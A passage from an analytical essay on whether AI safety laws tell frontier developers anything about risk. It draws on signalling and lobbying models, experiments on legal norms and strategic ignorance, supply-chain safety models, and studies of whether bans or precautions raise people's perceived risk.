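A gap of 0.005 allows ten labels. Beyond 0.25 not even two are possible, and a developer would learn nothing from a warning.

If the regulator can also ban products, it will do so often, because consumers don't fully believe its warnings. A regulator that wants consumption only 0.005 lower will ban the worst 10% of products. If consumers could judge quality as well as the regulator can, it would ban only 1%. This supports Schauer's view, because the regulator uses force when its information doesn't persuade.

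But the model also implies that people should learn more from a ban than from a warning. With a gap of 0.05, the regulator bans products with a quality below 0.31, whereas without bans, the worst label covers everything up to 0.53. Hanson explains that a regulator will call some products bad that it wouldn't be willing to ban. Most AI safety rules are not bans, but a developer should discount them less than warnings for the same reason.

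The direction of the regulator's bias also matters. Suppose a government wants wider use of AI than developers would choose, by 0.05. Its worst label would then cover only models with safety below 0.13, so a developer given that label should be very worried. AP reports that President Trump sees the AI industry as critical to global competition and the stock market, and has bristled at anything that might hinder it. A warning from his administration would therefore be harder to dismiss as exaggeration than one from a government known for its caution.

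Hanson explains on Overcoming Bias that, in his model, the person receiving advice knows less than the adviser. If a developer understands its own AI system better than the regulator does, it doesn't need to work out whether the regulator is exaggerating about that system. The cheap-talk objection therefore applies mainly to warnings about attackers, rivals and other matters on which the government may know more. Even there, the objection implies that a developer should discount a warning rather than ignore it, unless the developer and the government want very different things.

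### Votes that reflect politics

Developers have another reason for doubt when they don't know who influenced the legislators. Zerbini (2026), in *The Case for Lobbying Transparency*, models a politician who may be poorly informed and an interest group that sometimes gets to lobby him. When he is poorly informed, he too often picks the policy that will make him look competent if he isn't lobbied, and the one the group wants if he is. Voters who don't know whether he was lobbied can't tell which way to correct for his errors. In Zerbini's main model, once they know this, publishing what the lobbyists told him wouldn't help them further.

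Zerbini's voters are judging politicians, but a developer judging a risk has a similar problem. In the earlier example of the 101 legislators, a rule's passage should raise the developer's estimate from 20% to 33% if lobbyists had pushed for the rule, and to 86% if they had pushed against it. A developer that thinks the two equally likely should raise its estimate to about 42%, which is too high if the lobbyists were for the rule and far too low if they were against it. The developer will know what its own lobbyists did, but perhaps not what its rivals' did.

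A crisis can also lead a whole legislature to vote for show, since people want to act and, as Rasmusen notes, announcing an opinion is one way to do so. AI politics makes such votes likely. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a midterm exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. If there is a 30% chance that the 101 legislators would pass a rule for show regardless of their evidence, its passage should raise the developer's estimate from 20% to only 35%, instead of 57%.

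Large companies might support a rule because they expect it to burden their rivals. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said that AI companies seeking antitrust exemptions for safety work were "asking for barriers to entry". The makers of a competing product have a similar motive in Hanson's model, where they always prefer a regulator that can impose bans. A company's support for a rule is not evidence of danger if the company would back the rule whether the risk was serious or minor.

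This suspicion doesn't fit Anthropic's proposal very well. It would cover only developers that build very large models and have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Small competitors would be exempt, and the costs would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals.

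But Anthropic could benefit in other ways. Its draft would override some state laws. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to go through a federal judge. A few months earlier, the federal government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thinks the company's business interests outweighed its safety concerns. Anthropic has since said it will revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

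If a bill like this passed, other developers would have to work out which parts reflected danger and which reflected Anthropic's interests. The testing and reporting duties would cost Anthropic money, so developers could reasonably treat them as stronger evidence of danger than the limits on who can suspend a model.

### Weak rules, vetoes and delays

If a strict rule would raise a developer's estimate of a risk, some other outcome must lower it. Under Bayes' rule, the developer's present estimate must equal the average of its possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. If the developer expected its estimate to rise on average, its present estimate should already be higher.

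The table uses invented probabilities for what a legislature might do. The developer starts at 20%, spends $9 million and faces no penalty.

| What the legislature does | Chance if the risk is serious | Chance if it is minor | Developer's belief afterwards | Spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a strict rule | 30% | 10% | 43% | 11.5 |
| Passes a lenient rule | 20% | 30% | 14% | 8.3 |
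| Passes nothing | 50% | 60% | 17% | 8.6 |

The developer's average belief across the three outcomes is still 20%, but its average spending falls slightly to $8.94 million, because spending in this model rises more slowly than the estimated risk. The information is still useful, since the developer spends more when the danger is more likely to be real. But the strict rules that passed are not enough to show that lawmaking raises safety investment through information alone.

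The absence of a rule is often weak evidence about risk because legislatures have many reasons to do nothing. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled in September 2026. By December there were several competing bills, but lawmakers still hadn't agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones or whether to create a Senate committee for AI, according to AP. Lawmakers can disagree about both questions even if they agree about the danger.

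A developer also has to compare a lenient rule with what it expected. In a deadlocked legislature, even a weak rule may pass only when there is a good deal of alarm. Suppose the rule had a 20% chance of passing if the risk were serious and a 10% chance if it were minor. A developer that had put the probability of a serious risk at 20% should then raise it to 33% when the rule passes. A narrow rule may also leave other matters to other governments. Tam writes in *United States* that Connecticut's law concentrates on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection, while Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut's legislators may have left out such audits without thinking the danger smaller.

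A veto does not cancel what a developer learned from the vote before it. Suppose the 101 independent legislators pass a rule, raising the developer's estimate from 20% to 57%, and a governor then vetoes the rule. If the governor's judgement is right 55% of the time and independent of the legislators', the estimate should fall only to about 52%. It would return to 20% only if the governor were as reliable as the whole legislature. If the governor rejected the rule because it was too weak, or because it would drive companies out of the state, the veto would be no evidence that the risk is small.

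The greatest danger is that developers will be reassured when a government doesn't act. In Hanson's model, consumers take the absence of a ban as an endorsement of the product, because they know the regulator has examined it and could have banned it. A developer can reason the same way about a government with the power to stop its model's release, but only if that government has tested the model.

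A developer also cannot take a lenient rule as reassurance if it lobbied for that rule. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. If Congress adopted that threshold, another developer might infer that lawmakers saw little danger below it, but Anthropic would know that it had suggested the threshold and that its chief executive had put the chance of a very bad outcome at one in four.

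## How a rule can change spending without changing beliefs about risk

A rule can raise a developer's safety spending by more than its penalties explain, even if the developer learns nothing from it about risk. Staff and customers may think worse of a company that breaks the law. Managers may do what the rule asks without looking into the risk themselves. A rule that binds one company may also change how much another company thinks is worth spending on safety.

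These possibilities make the informational effect harder to identify. If the original developer raises its safety budget from $9 million to $13.1 million after a rule with no fine, it may have doubled its estimate of the risk, as in the first section's example. Or it may still put the risk at 1% and be spending more for one of these other reasons.

### Disapproval of lawbreakers

A social norm is a shared view of what people in a group ought to do, upheld by approval and disapproval. It is hard to show that a law has changed a norm, because legislatures often ban things people already dislike. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger address this problem in *Law and Norms* (2023) by comparing actions just below and just above a legal limit. Selling alcohol to someone aged 17 years and 11 months does about as much harm as selling it to someone two months older. Without a law, people should judge the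 two sales almost alike, so if they judge the illegal one much more harshly, the law is the likely cause.

The published article covers about 7,000 participants in the UK, the US and China. An earlier working paper, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021), gives detailed results for 1,248 people in the UK. They read short stories about five kinds of conduct and rated how appropriate each was on a four-point scale, scored from −1 (very inappropriate) to +1 (very appropriate). Each participant saw only one version of each story, so nobody could compare the legal act with the illegal one.

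| Conduct | Just legal | Just illegal | Fall in rating, across UK samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex with a young person | 16 years 1 month | 15 years 11 months | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Selling alcohol to a young person | 18 years 1 month | 17 years 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Bringing in undeclared cash | €100 below the limit | €100 above the limit | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Driving after drinking | 0.079% blood alcohol | 0.081% blood alcohol | 0.38 to 0.61 |
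| Speeding on a motorway | 69 mph | 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

Neighbouring points on the scale are 0.67 apart, so a fall of 1 is about one and a half steps on the scale. The results for driving are weaker, and among students the estimated effect of the speed limit was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Some participants could win £30 if their rating matched the most common one in their group. This rewarded them for reporting the norm, meaning what other people think. But they could also have matched each other by rating everything illegal as inappropriate. The researchers therefore asked another group for personal opinions, with no prize for matching, and paid a further group for guessing those opinions. Ratings still fell at the legal limits. In follow-up experiments, they did not fall similarly at arbitrary limits unrelated to the law.

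The harm hardly changes at the legal limit, so new beliefs about risk can't easily explain these falls. A participant would have to think that alcohol suddenly becomes much safer on a person's eighteenth birthday.

Lane and colleagues explain the disapproval with a model in which people care what others infer about their character. Suppose shopkeepers' concern for harm is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and everyone below 6 would sell alcohol to a particular youth. The average seller scores 3. If the sale becomes illegal and the penalty deters everyone above 4, the average seller scores 2. The sale does no more harm than before, but a neighbour who sees it should now think worse of the shopkeeper. People who weren't there, such as a future employer, can also learn about the sale from a conviction.

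In this model, disapproval depends partly on enforcement. If nobody ever caught an illegal seller, the law would deter no one, so the neighbour would learn no more about the shopkeeper than without the law. The model also predicts less disapproval when people can break a law by accident or when police can't measure the offence accurately, which may explain the weaker results for driving. But some legal scholars think people regard obeying the law as a duty, in which case even an unenforced law could lead people to disapprove of those who break it.

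Under the model, a developer would lose more respect for not publishing a safety report that the law clearly requires than for taking slightly less than "reasonable care". Anyone can check whether the report was published, and a developer could hardly forget to publish it. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the developer's care was reasonable.

Even mild disapproval could have a large effect on spending. Suppose a rule requires developers to spend at least $12 million on safety but carries no fine. The original developer would otherwise spend $9 million. Complying would leave it only about $0.7 million worse off, because the extra work also reduces its expected losses. It would comply if falling short would cost it more than that in lost customers or staff. If falling short would cost it $5 million, it would meet any standard up to $19 million. In both cases, it would spend more while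 still estimating the risk at 1%.

Lane and colleagues measured opinions about individuals in invented stories, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with AI companies. They also cite evidence about behaviour. Funk (2007) found that turnout fell when four Swiss cantons abolished the legal duty to vote, although the fine for not voting had mostly been under a dollar. Wittlin (2011) found that a seatbelt law in one US state affected people in neighbouring states, where it carried no penalty. The voting result is better evidence of a norm, because drivers in neighbouring states might have inferred from the law that driving without a seatbelt was dangerous.

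Some scholars want regulators to use norms deliberately. Geisinger (2016), in *Reconceiving the Internal and Social Enforcement Effects of Expressive Regulation*, describes rules that work through guilt and social pressure and cost the state very little to enforce. Legal scholars have mostly assumed that social pressure works only in small, close-knit groups whose members deal with each other regularly. Geisinger argues that regulation can extend it to large groups by making it easier for people to see and punish bad behaviour. For example, a government could require people to report information that their friends or colleagues would act on.

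A disclosure rule may work unusually well in frontier AI, because there are few developers and they compete for many of the same researchers. If developers had to publish what safety work they do, a researcher choosing between two job offers could easily see which company did less. Safety staff could also cite the rule in budget meetings.

Geisinger's smoking example shows how hard it is to separate a norm from a belief about risk. He says that smoking laws changed the social meaning of smoking from cool to dirty and unhealthy. "Dirty" mostly expresses disapproval, but "unhealthy" is a claim about danger. Similarly, when a developer's staff start to call a practice reckless, they may be expressing a new norm, a new estimate of the risk, or both.

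### Knowing what others will do

Drivers don't need the threat of a penalty or disapproval to obey McAdams's one-way sign, because the sign creates what economists call a focal point, an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to choose it. *Norms as obligations* (Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill, 2025) cites several experiments in which a rule, or just an announcement from a third party, helped people coordinate.

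Two developers deciding whether to delay a release for extra tests might be in the same position as the drivers. Suppose the tests cost each developer $2 million and reduce its expected losses by $5 million. If both delay, each is $3 million better off. If only one delays, it also loses $10 million of business, which leaves it $7 million worse off. Its rival gains $1 million of that business, and other companies take the rest.

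Each developer should then delay only if it thinks the other is more than 78% likely to do so. If both put the chance at 50%, neither will delay, although both would be better off if both did. A rule with no penalty might raise both estimates to 90%, and both developers would then delay to run the tests without having changed their minds about how dangerous their models are.

But if the rival would gain the whole $10 million, each developer would do better to release its model at once, whatever it expected the other to do. Only an expected penalty of more than $7 million would make them delay. When developers compete directly for the same customers, most of what one company loses goes to its rivals, so an unenforced rule probably can't stop them from racing to release. Such a rule could do more to establish, for example, a common format for incident reports, because each company benefits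 from using the same format as the others.

### Following a rule instead of investigating

A developer might also follow a rule because it considers the question settled. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legal rule gives people a reason to stop weighing a decision themselves, because the authority that made the rule has already done so. Someone who accepts the authority no longer needs the facts they would otherwise have used to decide.

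Hoeft and colleagues tested this online with 784 US residents. Each participant chose between option A, which paid them 60 cents, and option B, which paid them 50. A coin toss had decided which option would give a second person 50 cents and which would give that person 10. Participants could look up the result of the toss before choosing, which was free for some and cost others one cent. One group chose without guidance, a second was asked to choose A, and a third was asked to choose B. The experimenters gave no reason for the request, threatened no punishment and reminded participants that they were free to ignore it.

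Only 25% of participants who received a request looked up how their choice would affect the other person, compared with 32% of those who received none. It made no difference whether the request was to take the extra ten cents or give it up. People largely did as the experimenters asked, even when this cost them money. Some of those asked to choose B looked up the coin toss, saw that B was worse for both people, and chose it anyway.

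The evidence that searching fell is fairly weak. The drop from 32% to 25% only just passes the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.04). When searching was free, the share who searched fell from about 40% to 35%, and when it cost a cent, from about 22% to 16%. Neither drop is significant by itself. Charging one cent reduced searching much more than the requests did. The researchers did not register their hypotheses in advance, and they had only about an even chance of detecting a real difference between the two kinds of request.

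The participants were also following a request from strangers, with ten cents at stake. Hoeft and colleagues think a real law would have a stronger effect because lawmakers have more authority than experimenters. But a frontier developer has far more reason than the participants to look into the matter for itself, since it has researchers and lawyers and may have billions of dollars at stake. The experimenters kept the stakes low to represent everyday decisions. Their results may therefore apply better to a busy product team working through a compliance checklist than to a board deciding whether to release a model.

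If a developer did respond this way, a rule could increase its spending while reducing what it knows. Suppose the original developer spends $2 million of its $9 million on an open-ended search for unknown dangers, and a rule then mandates a list of tests costing $3 million. The developer adds the tests but drops the search, assuming that the regulator has already decided what to look for. Its spending rises to $10 million, but it is now less likely to discover a danger that isn't on the list.

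This habit would also weaken the informational effect, because a manager who treats a rule as an instruction has no reason to infer anything about the risk from the legislators' votes. But if a rule required developers to look for new dangers and explain how they did it, the same habit would lead to more investigation.

### Avoiding bad news

Some companies have a more calculated reason not to investigate. *The Shaping of Information Flow in Law and Life* (Allenbach and Zeckhauser, 2026) uses the term "strategic information asceticism" for turning down useful information that one could get at a reasonable cost, because others might use it against them. The term covers a patient who refuses a genetic test because his insurer might find out the result, but not one who refuses because he dreads the result. Similarly, a landlord may avoid testing a flat for lead if a positive result would force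 her to remove it.

The paper's main example is a company that could run a trial project with a city before bidding for a contract. The trial would reveal how attractive the market is, but a disclosure law might let a competitor see the results. With invented payoffs, the company expects 125 if it bids without a trial, 128 if it runs one and keeps the results private, and 112 if it has to share them. It should run the trial only if it thinks it has at least a 77% chance of keeping the results private. A disclosure law can therefore discourage companies from collecting the information it was meant to spread.

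A developer could face the same choice about testing its own model. The developer in the previous sections sees a 20% chance that a risk is serious (a 3% chance of harm) rather than minor (a 0.5% chance). A $1 million test that shows which it is would be worth buying, because the developer could then spend $16.3 million on safety if the risk is serious and $6.1 million if it is minor, instead of $9 million either way. After paying for the test, it would be about $0.8 million better off on average.

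Now suppose a rule requires developers to report bad results, and a report leads to a delay that costs $10 million. With a 20% chance of a bad result, the test now has an extra expected cost of $2 million, and the developer is better off not running it. Skipping the test is the better choice whenever a bad result would cost more than about $3.8 million. If the risk is serious, a developer that skips the test will spend $9 million on safety instead of $16.3 million, and the chance of harm will be 0.30% instead of 0.17%.

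The developer's incentive to test depends on how the law treats ignorance. Allenbach and Zeckhauser compare several approaches:

- If the law punishes only what a company actually knew, ignorance protects it, so it has a strong reason not to look.
- Under strict liability, a company pays for harm whether or not it knew of the danger, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant.
- Negligence law asks what a reasonable company would have known. An American court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because they hadn't equipped their boats with radios, which could have warned them.
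- The doctrine of wilful blindness treats a company that deliberately avoids confirming a strong suspicion as if it knew.

Lawmakers can also make the test compulsory. In the example with the $10 million delay, an expected penalty of more than about $1.2 million for skipping the test would be enough to make the developer run it. The developer would then change its beliefs about the risk by learning from the test, not by inferring anything from the legislators' judgement.

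### Rules that bind another company

A developer may change its safety spending because of a rule that doesn't apply to it at all. This is how a weak standard backfires in the model that Laufer and colleagues built. In its simplest version, the developer first brings a product to safety level a, at a cost of a². A specialist company that adapts the product, perhaps for medical screening, then raises it to level b, at a cost of (b − a)². The product earns revenue equal to b, since customers pay more for a safer one. If the companies split the revenue equally, their profits are

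developer: b/2 − a²

specialist: b/2 − (b − a)²

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. If a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, the developer earns more by stopping its own safety work altogether, even though the product was already safer than that. The table shows the results for several rules, with the same equal split.

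| Rule | Developer's safety cost | Specialist's safety cost | Total safety cost | Final safety level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.38 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.49 |
| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.003 | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.60 |
| Developer must reach 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1.00 |

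When the specialist must reach 0.49, total spending on safety almost doubles, yet the product becomes slightly less safe. Spending rises because each company's costs grow with the square of the work it does, so having one company do everything costs much more than having two share it. Neither company in the model learns anything about risk, because both know exactly how safe the product is from the start. A rise in total spending therefore doesn't show that a rule has alarmed the industry. To find an informational effect, researchers would have to measure what developers believe as well as what they spend.

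With an equal revenue split, a requirement below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer earns more by doing its usual share. A requirement between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, and one above 0.50 makes it safer. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some weak requirement on the specialist reduces safety whenever both companies get part of the revenue. The range of harmful requirements is wider when the developer gets a larger share of the revenue.

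Requirements on both companies work much better. In the last row of the table, the safety level doubles, and each company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. The rule commits both companies to this level. They could have agreed to it without a rule, but neither could have trusted the other to keep its word. Each pays for all of its own safety work but gets only half of the resulting revenue, so each would gain by doing less than it had promised.

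Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation. A developer could want a binding rule because it would profit from other companies' safety work, even if it thinks its own models are no more dangerous than before. If the two developers in the earlier release example were competing for the same $10 million of business, both would welcome an expected penalty of more than $7 million for skipping the tests, because each would end up $3 million better off. OpenAI's request for mandatory national rules is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous OpenAI thinks its models are.

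Tsoy models a similar supply chain in more detail, with one provider of a language model and several companies that use it to compete for customers. In his example, the companies are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much data to collect for safety training and then negotiates a fee with each company. The companies can add their own safety data before deciding how much to sell.

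The provider's data add to the company's own, although they may count for less because they are less relevant to the company's work. Suppose a travel agency wants the equivalent of 100,000 examples. If the provider's data are worth 60,000, the agency will collect the other 40,000 itself. If a rule makes the provider increase its contribution to 80,000, the agency needs to collect only 20,000. It then spends less on safety, even if it thinks accidents are as likely and as costly as before.

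Competition among the companies has the opposite effect in Tsoy's model. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. For example, suppose two companies sell fairly similar products (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), the most any customer would pay is 1, and each company has costs of 0.50 per sale. If one cuts its costs to 0.45 by making its chatbot safer, its operating profit rises by 36% and its rival's falls by 13%. Each company ignores the harm to its rivals, so companies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

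Tsoy finds that a minimum safety level raises safety investment whether it applies to the provider or to the companies that use its model. A strict minimum also reduces their profits, so companies may adopt AI more slowly or the provider may leave the market. In Laufer's model, the result differs for weak requirements on the specialist. But in both models, a rule changes what companies spend even though they learn nothing about danger from it.

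Neither model covers rival frontier developers, where a rule on one could raise or lower the other's safety spending. Suppose a rule makes a rival's AI model safer. If the developer had an accident, its customers would have a better alternative, so its potential loss might rise from $10 billion to $12 billion. It would increase its safety spending from $9 million to $10 million. If the rule instead kept the rival's AI model off the market for a year, those customers would have no alternative. The developer's potential loss might fall to $8 billion and its safety spending to $7.9 million. In both cases, it would still put the risk at 1%.

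## Do people read risk into a law?

The dispute over whether rules tell developers about risk starts with whether anyone takes a law as evidence of danger. Experimenters can test this by telling some people that a law has passed and others that it hasn't, then asking everyone how large the risk is. A few research groups have run this experiment or a similar one, mostly with members of the public and students, but none asked about AI.

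### A fictional ban on LED lights

Tena-Sánchez and León asked 505 people online whether LED lights cause cataracts. Everyone read that LEDs would soon replace ordinary bulbs and that the first four studies of their safety were inconclusive. Three had found that long, repeated and close exposure could damage the eyes, while the fourth had found no real evidence of harm. A control group of 101 people answered without being told about any law.

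Four more groups of 101 read that the researchers had a report settling the matter, and that some participants, chosen at random to act as legislators, had voted on whether to ban LEDs. In two groups, the legislators had voted without seeing the report and would earn money if their votes matched it. In the other two, they had seen the report before voting and would earn extra if their votes matched it. Participants then chose one of five answers, from 1 (exposure does not raise the chance of cataracts) to 5 (exposure makes cataracts certain).

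| Group | Had the legislators seen the report? | Did the ban pass? | Mean perceived risk | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | – | 1.73 | 0.99 |
| 1 | No | Yes | 1.97 | 0.98 |
| 2 | No | No | 1.79 | 0.95 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 1.98 | 1.16 |
| 4 | Yes | No | 1.69 | 1.05 |

Legislators in groups 1 and 2 had no expert information, so people could learn about the risk only from the legislators' combined votes. These groups tested Dharmapala and McAdams's theory. Groups 3 and 4 tested the researchers' own suggestion that laws inform people by revealing what experts know. Under both theories, people should see the risk as higher after a ban passes and lower after one is voted down.

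The five groups did not differ significantly (p = .145). If the news had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about one time in seven. The researchers then merged the two groups that had read about a ban into one, and the two that had read about a failed ban into another. Perceived risk was .243 higher in the merged ban group than in the control group, a difference that was significant in their test (p = .045). In the merged failed-ban group, it was almost the same as in the control group.

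A rise of .243 is equivalent to about one participant in four moving up one answer, such as from no extra risk to a little. In *¿Existe la Función "Informativa" de la Ley?*, Tena-Sánchez, León and Noguera (2018) call the effect modest, but suggest that it could spread to more people and might be stronger for more serious dangers.

### How much the LED result can support

The researchers combined the groups only after the planned comparison had failed. Combining groups 1 and 3 is sensible, since both theories predict a rise after a ban. But the researchers could also have grouped people by whether the legislators had seen the report, and each extra way of dividing the data makes it more likely that they would find a significant difference by luck. They also used a one-sided test, which can detect only a rise. A two-sided test of the same difference gives a p-value of about .053, just above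 the usual limit of .05.

The failure of the planned test is equally weak evidence that laws don't inform people. Statisticians call an experiment's chance of detecting a real effect of a given size its power. With a standard deviation of about 1.03, the uncertainty (standard error) in the difference between two groups of 101 is

1.03 × √(2/101) ≈ 0.145

A true difference of .243 is 1.68 times this, and a two-sided test requires the observed difference to be at least 1.96 times it. Chance would push the result over that line only about 39% of the time. To detect the effect 80% of the time, each group would need about

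2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (0.243/1.03)² ≈ 280 people

This calculation assumes that the true effect is as large as the observed one. The true effect is probably smaller, because small experiments tend to produce significant results only when chance has exaggerated the effect. If it were half as large, the power would fall to about 13% and each group would need more than 1,100 people. The pooled data are compatible with anything from no effect to one twice the size reported.

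The control group may not be the best comparison, since its members had read nothing about a vote. Everyone in the other groups had read about one, and the pooled ban groups differed from the pooled no-ban groups by .233 (two-sided p ≈ .023). This is the experiment's best evidence for an informational effect, though it too depends on grouping the data after the planned test had failed.

These figures come from presentation slides. Noguera and León (2014) tested the same question experimentally in *Is There an Informative Effect of Law?*, published in the *Journal of Law and Society*. Where the two sources differ, the journal article is a better authority than the slides.

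### What the participants seem to have inferred

A participant who followed Bayes' rule should have learned far more from a ban if the legislators had seen the report than if they hadn't. Legislators who had seen it knew whether LEDs were harmful and would earn extra for voting accordingly, so their ban should have made people almost certain that LEDs were harmful. But perceived risk was 1.98 when the legislators had seen the report and 1.97 when they hadn't. The mean and spread of the answers in group 3 imply that at least a third of its members thought LEDs did not raise the risk at all.

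Similarly, when legislators who had seen the report did not pass a ban, people should have concluded that LEDs were probably safe, which would bring the average close to 1. The average was 1.69, barely below the control group's 1.73. Some participants may have skimmed the text or not believed the story.

The legislators in group 1 were a poor test of the jury theorem because they had read the same four studies as everyone else. Three of those studies pointed to harm, so most of the legislators could be expected to vote for a ban, and a predictable vote provides little new information. Even a rational participant might therefore have learned almost nothing from the ban, and a larger response would not have confirmed Dharmapala and McAdams's theory.

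If the ban did raise perceived risk, people probably responded to the ban itself without asking how much the legislators knew. Tena-Sánchez and colleagues list several possible explanations, including social proof, or taking other people's behaviour as a sign of what is correct. Leon-Medina, Noguera and Tena-Sánchez (2012), in *Rationality, frames, and social influence*, favour the related idea that a ban puts people in a conforming frame of mind, so they adjust their beliefs to match what they take to be the dominant view among their peers. They designed a further online experiment to test this, with two control groups and four groups that learned the result of a vote.

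These explanations are hard to tell apart from a change in norms. Lane and colleagues found in their experiments on legal limits that people judge conduct more harshly when it is illegal, and someone who comes to disapprove of a product may also rate it as more dangerous.

### Two experiments on speeding

Tena-Sánchez (2016), in *¿Existe una función “informativa” de la ley?*, tested the same two theories in the laboratory. His mock legislatures couldn't punish anyone and had no special standing with the other participants, so he could attribute any effect to what the law communicated. This is a cleaner test than a real law would allow, but it also removes some of the reasons people might trust a real legislature.

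The first experiment, in Oxford, had 32 people in the control group and 31 in the treatment group. Everyone read short extracts from technical reports on drink-driving, speeding and phone use at the wheel. In the treatment group, five randomly chosen people then voted on whether to cut speed limits across the European Union by 5 km/h. A technical report had estimated the effect of the cut, but the voters couldn't see it until the end. Each would earn £5 if their vote agreed with the report. The whole group then heard that the measure had passed.

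The second experiment used 57 trainee teachers in Barcelona, and this time the legislators saw the report before voting. In both experiments, participants estimated how much more likely an accident becomes when a driver exceeds the limit by 10 km/h. They answered once for themselves and once for any driver.

| Experiment | Whose risk | Median, control group | Median, after the vote | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
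| Oxford | Own | 20% | 25% | 0.23 |
| Oxford | Any driver | 25% | 20% | 0.76 |
| Barcelona | Own | 20% | 20% | 0.70 |
| Barcelona | Any driver | 20% | 20% | 0.84 |

Participants also answered two questions about drinking and two about phone use, again once for themselves and once for any driver. These questions partly served to disguise the purpose of the experiment. Only one of the twelve comparisons in the two experiments was significant. In Barcelona, people who had heard about the speed law thought they would miss more traffic signals while on the phone (a median of 60%, against 50% in the control group). Tena-Sánchez sets this result aside because neither theory explains it. Twelve independent tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one such result by luck.

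He rejects both theories based on these results, but the experiments were too small to support that conclusion. With about 30 people in each group, each experiment had only about a 15% chance of detecting an effect as large as the LED one. If the effect were that large here, there would be about a 72% chance that neither experiment detected it. They could reliably have detected only an effect about three times as large.

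Speeding was also a difficult subject for the test because people already have views about it, and one of the extracts stated that traffic speed is the most important risk factor for road deaths. The question was ambiguous too, because a driver who exceeds a newly lowered limit by 10 km/h is driving more slowly than one who exceeded the old limit by the same amount.

Tena-Sánchez suggests that politicians may still change people's beliefs through their arguments for a law. He would not count that as an informational effect in the strict sense, because people would be responding to the debate and might have done so even if the law had failed.

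### Precautions against mobile-phone radiation

Researchers who study radiation have asked a similar question about health advice. According to *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, health authorities in several countries advise people on how to use mobile devices cautiously, and want to protect the public without alarming it unduly. But if people take a precaution as a sign of danger, the advice itself may alarm them.

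In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) ran an experiment with 246 students and employees at the University of Innsbruck in Austria. All participants read that an international commission considered the current limits on exposure adequate. One group read nothing more about protection. A second read that the commission still recommended keeping exposure as low as possible. A third read that many local communities wanted phone masts kept away from places such as schools and hospitals. The fourth read that Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter as a precaution in places where people spend long periods.

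Participants then rated how threatened they felt on a seven-point scale. All three precautions raised the average rating. The increase was statistically significant for the Swiss limits and the protection of sensitive places, but not quite for the commission's recommendation (p = .074). The effect was small, with the precautions accounting for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Before reading the text, the groups had given similar ratings to six other risks, including smoking and nuclear power, which makes it less likely that one group contained more anxious people.

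The Swiss limits are the closest of these precautions to an enacted safety rule. They did not bind anyone in Innsbruck, so fear of penalties can't explain why people there felt more threatened. People seem to have taken the limits as a sign of danger even though the text described them as precautionary, meaning that the Swiss government had acted without proof of harm.

Half of the participants also read that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether current protection was enough, but this sentence had no significant effect. People therefore responded more to what a government or commission had done than to the scientific doubt behind it, although the researchers think the sentence may have been too weak.

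In a second experiment with 84 people, some read that many local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts go. This did not significantly raise their sense of threat, but it lowered their trust that the authorities were protecting public health. An experiment this small could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, so rules about procedure may still sometimes alarm people.

Later results have been mixed. *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* (Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis (a combined analysis of earlier studies) in which precautionary information raised perceived risk. It also cites individual studies that found no increase, or an increase only in some groups, such as people with low anxiety.

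Their own experiment, for which they registered their hypotheses in advance, was much larger, with 2,169 people in Germany and Greece. One group read basic information about mobile-phone radiation. A second also read practical advice on reducing exposure, and a third read the advice plus an explanation of how precaution differs from the prevention of known harms. The table gives the average answers on seven-point scales.

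| What people rated | Basic text | With advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about radiation from phones and masts | 3.31 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| Danger of phones if you take no precautions | 3.90 | 4.26 | 4.34 |
| Danger of phones if you take precautions | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.27 |
| Trust in radiation authorities | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.37 |

The advice alone increased the perceived danger of using a phone without precautions, but it did not significantly increase worry or reduce trust. The researchers had hoped the explanation would reassure people, but it left its readers more worried than those who had read only the basic text.

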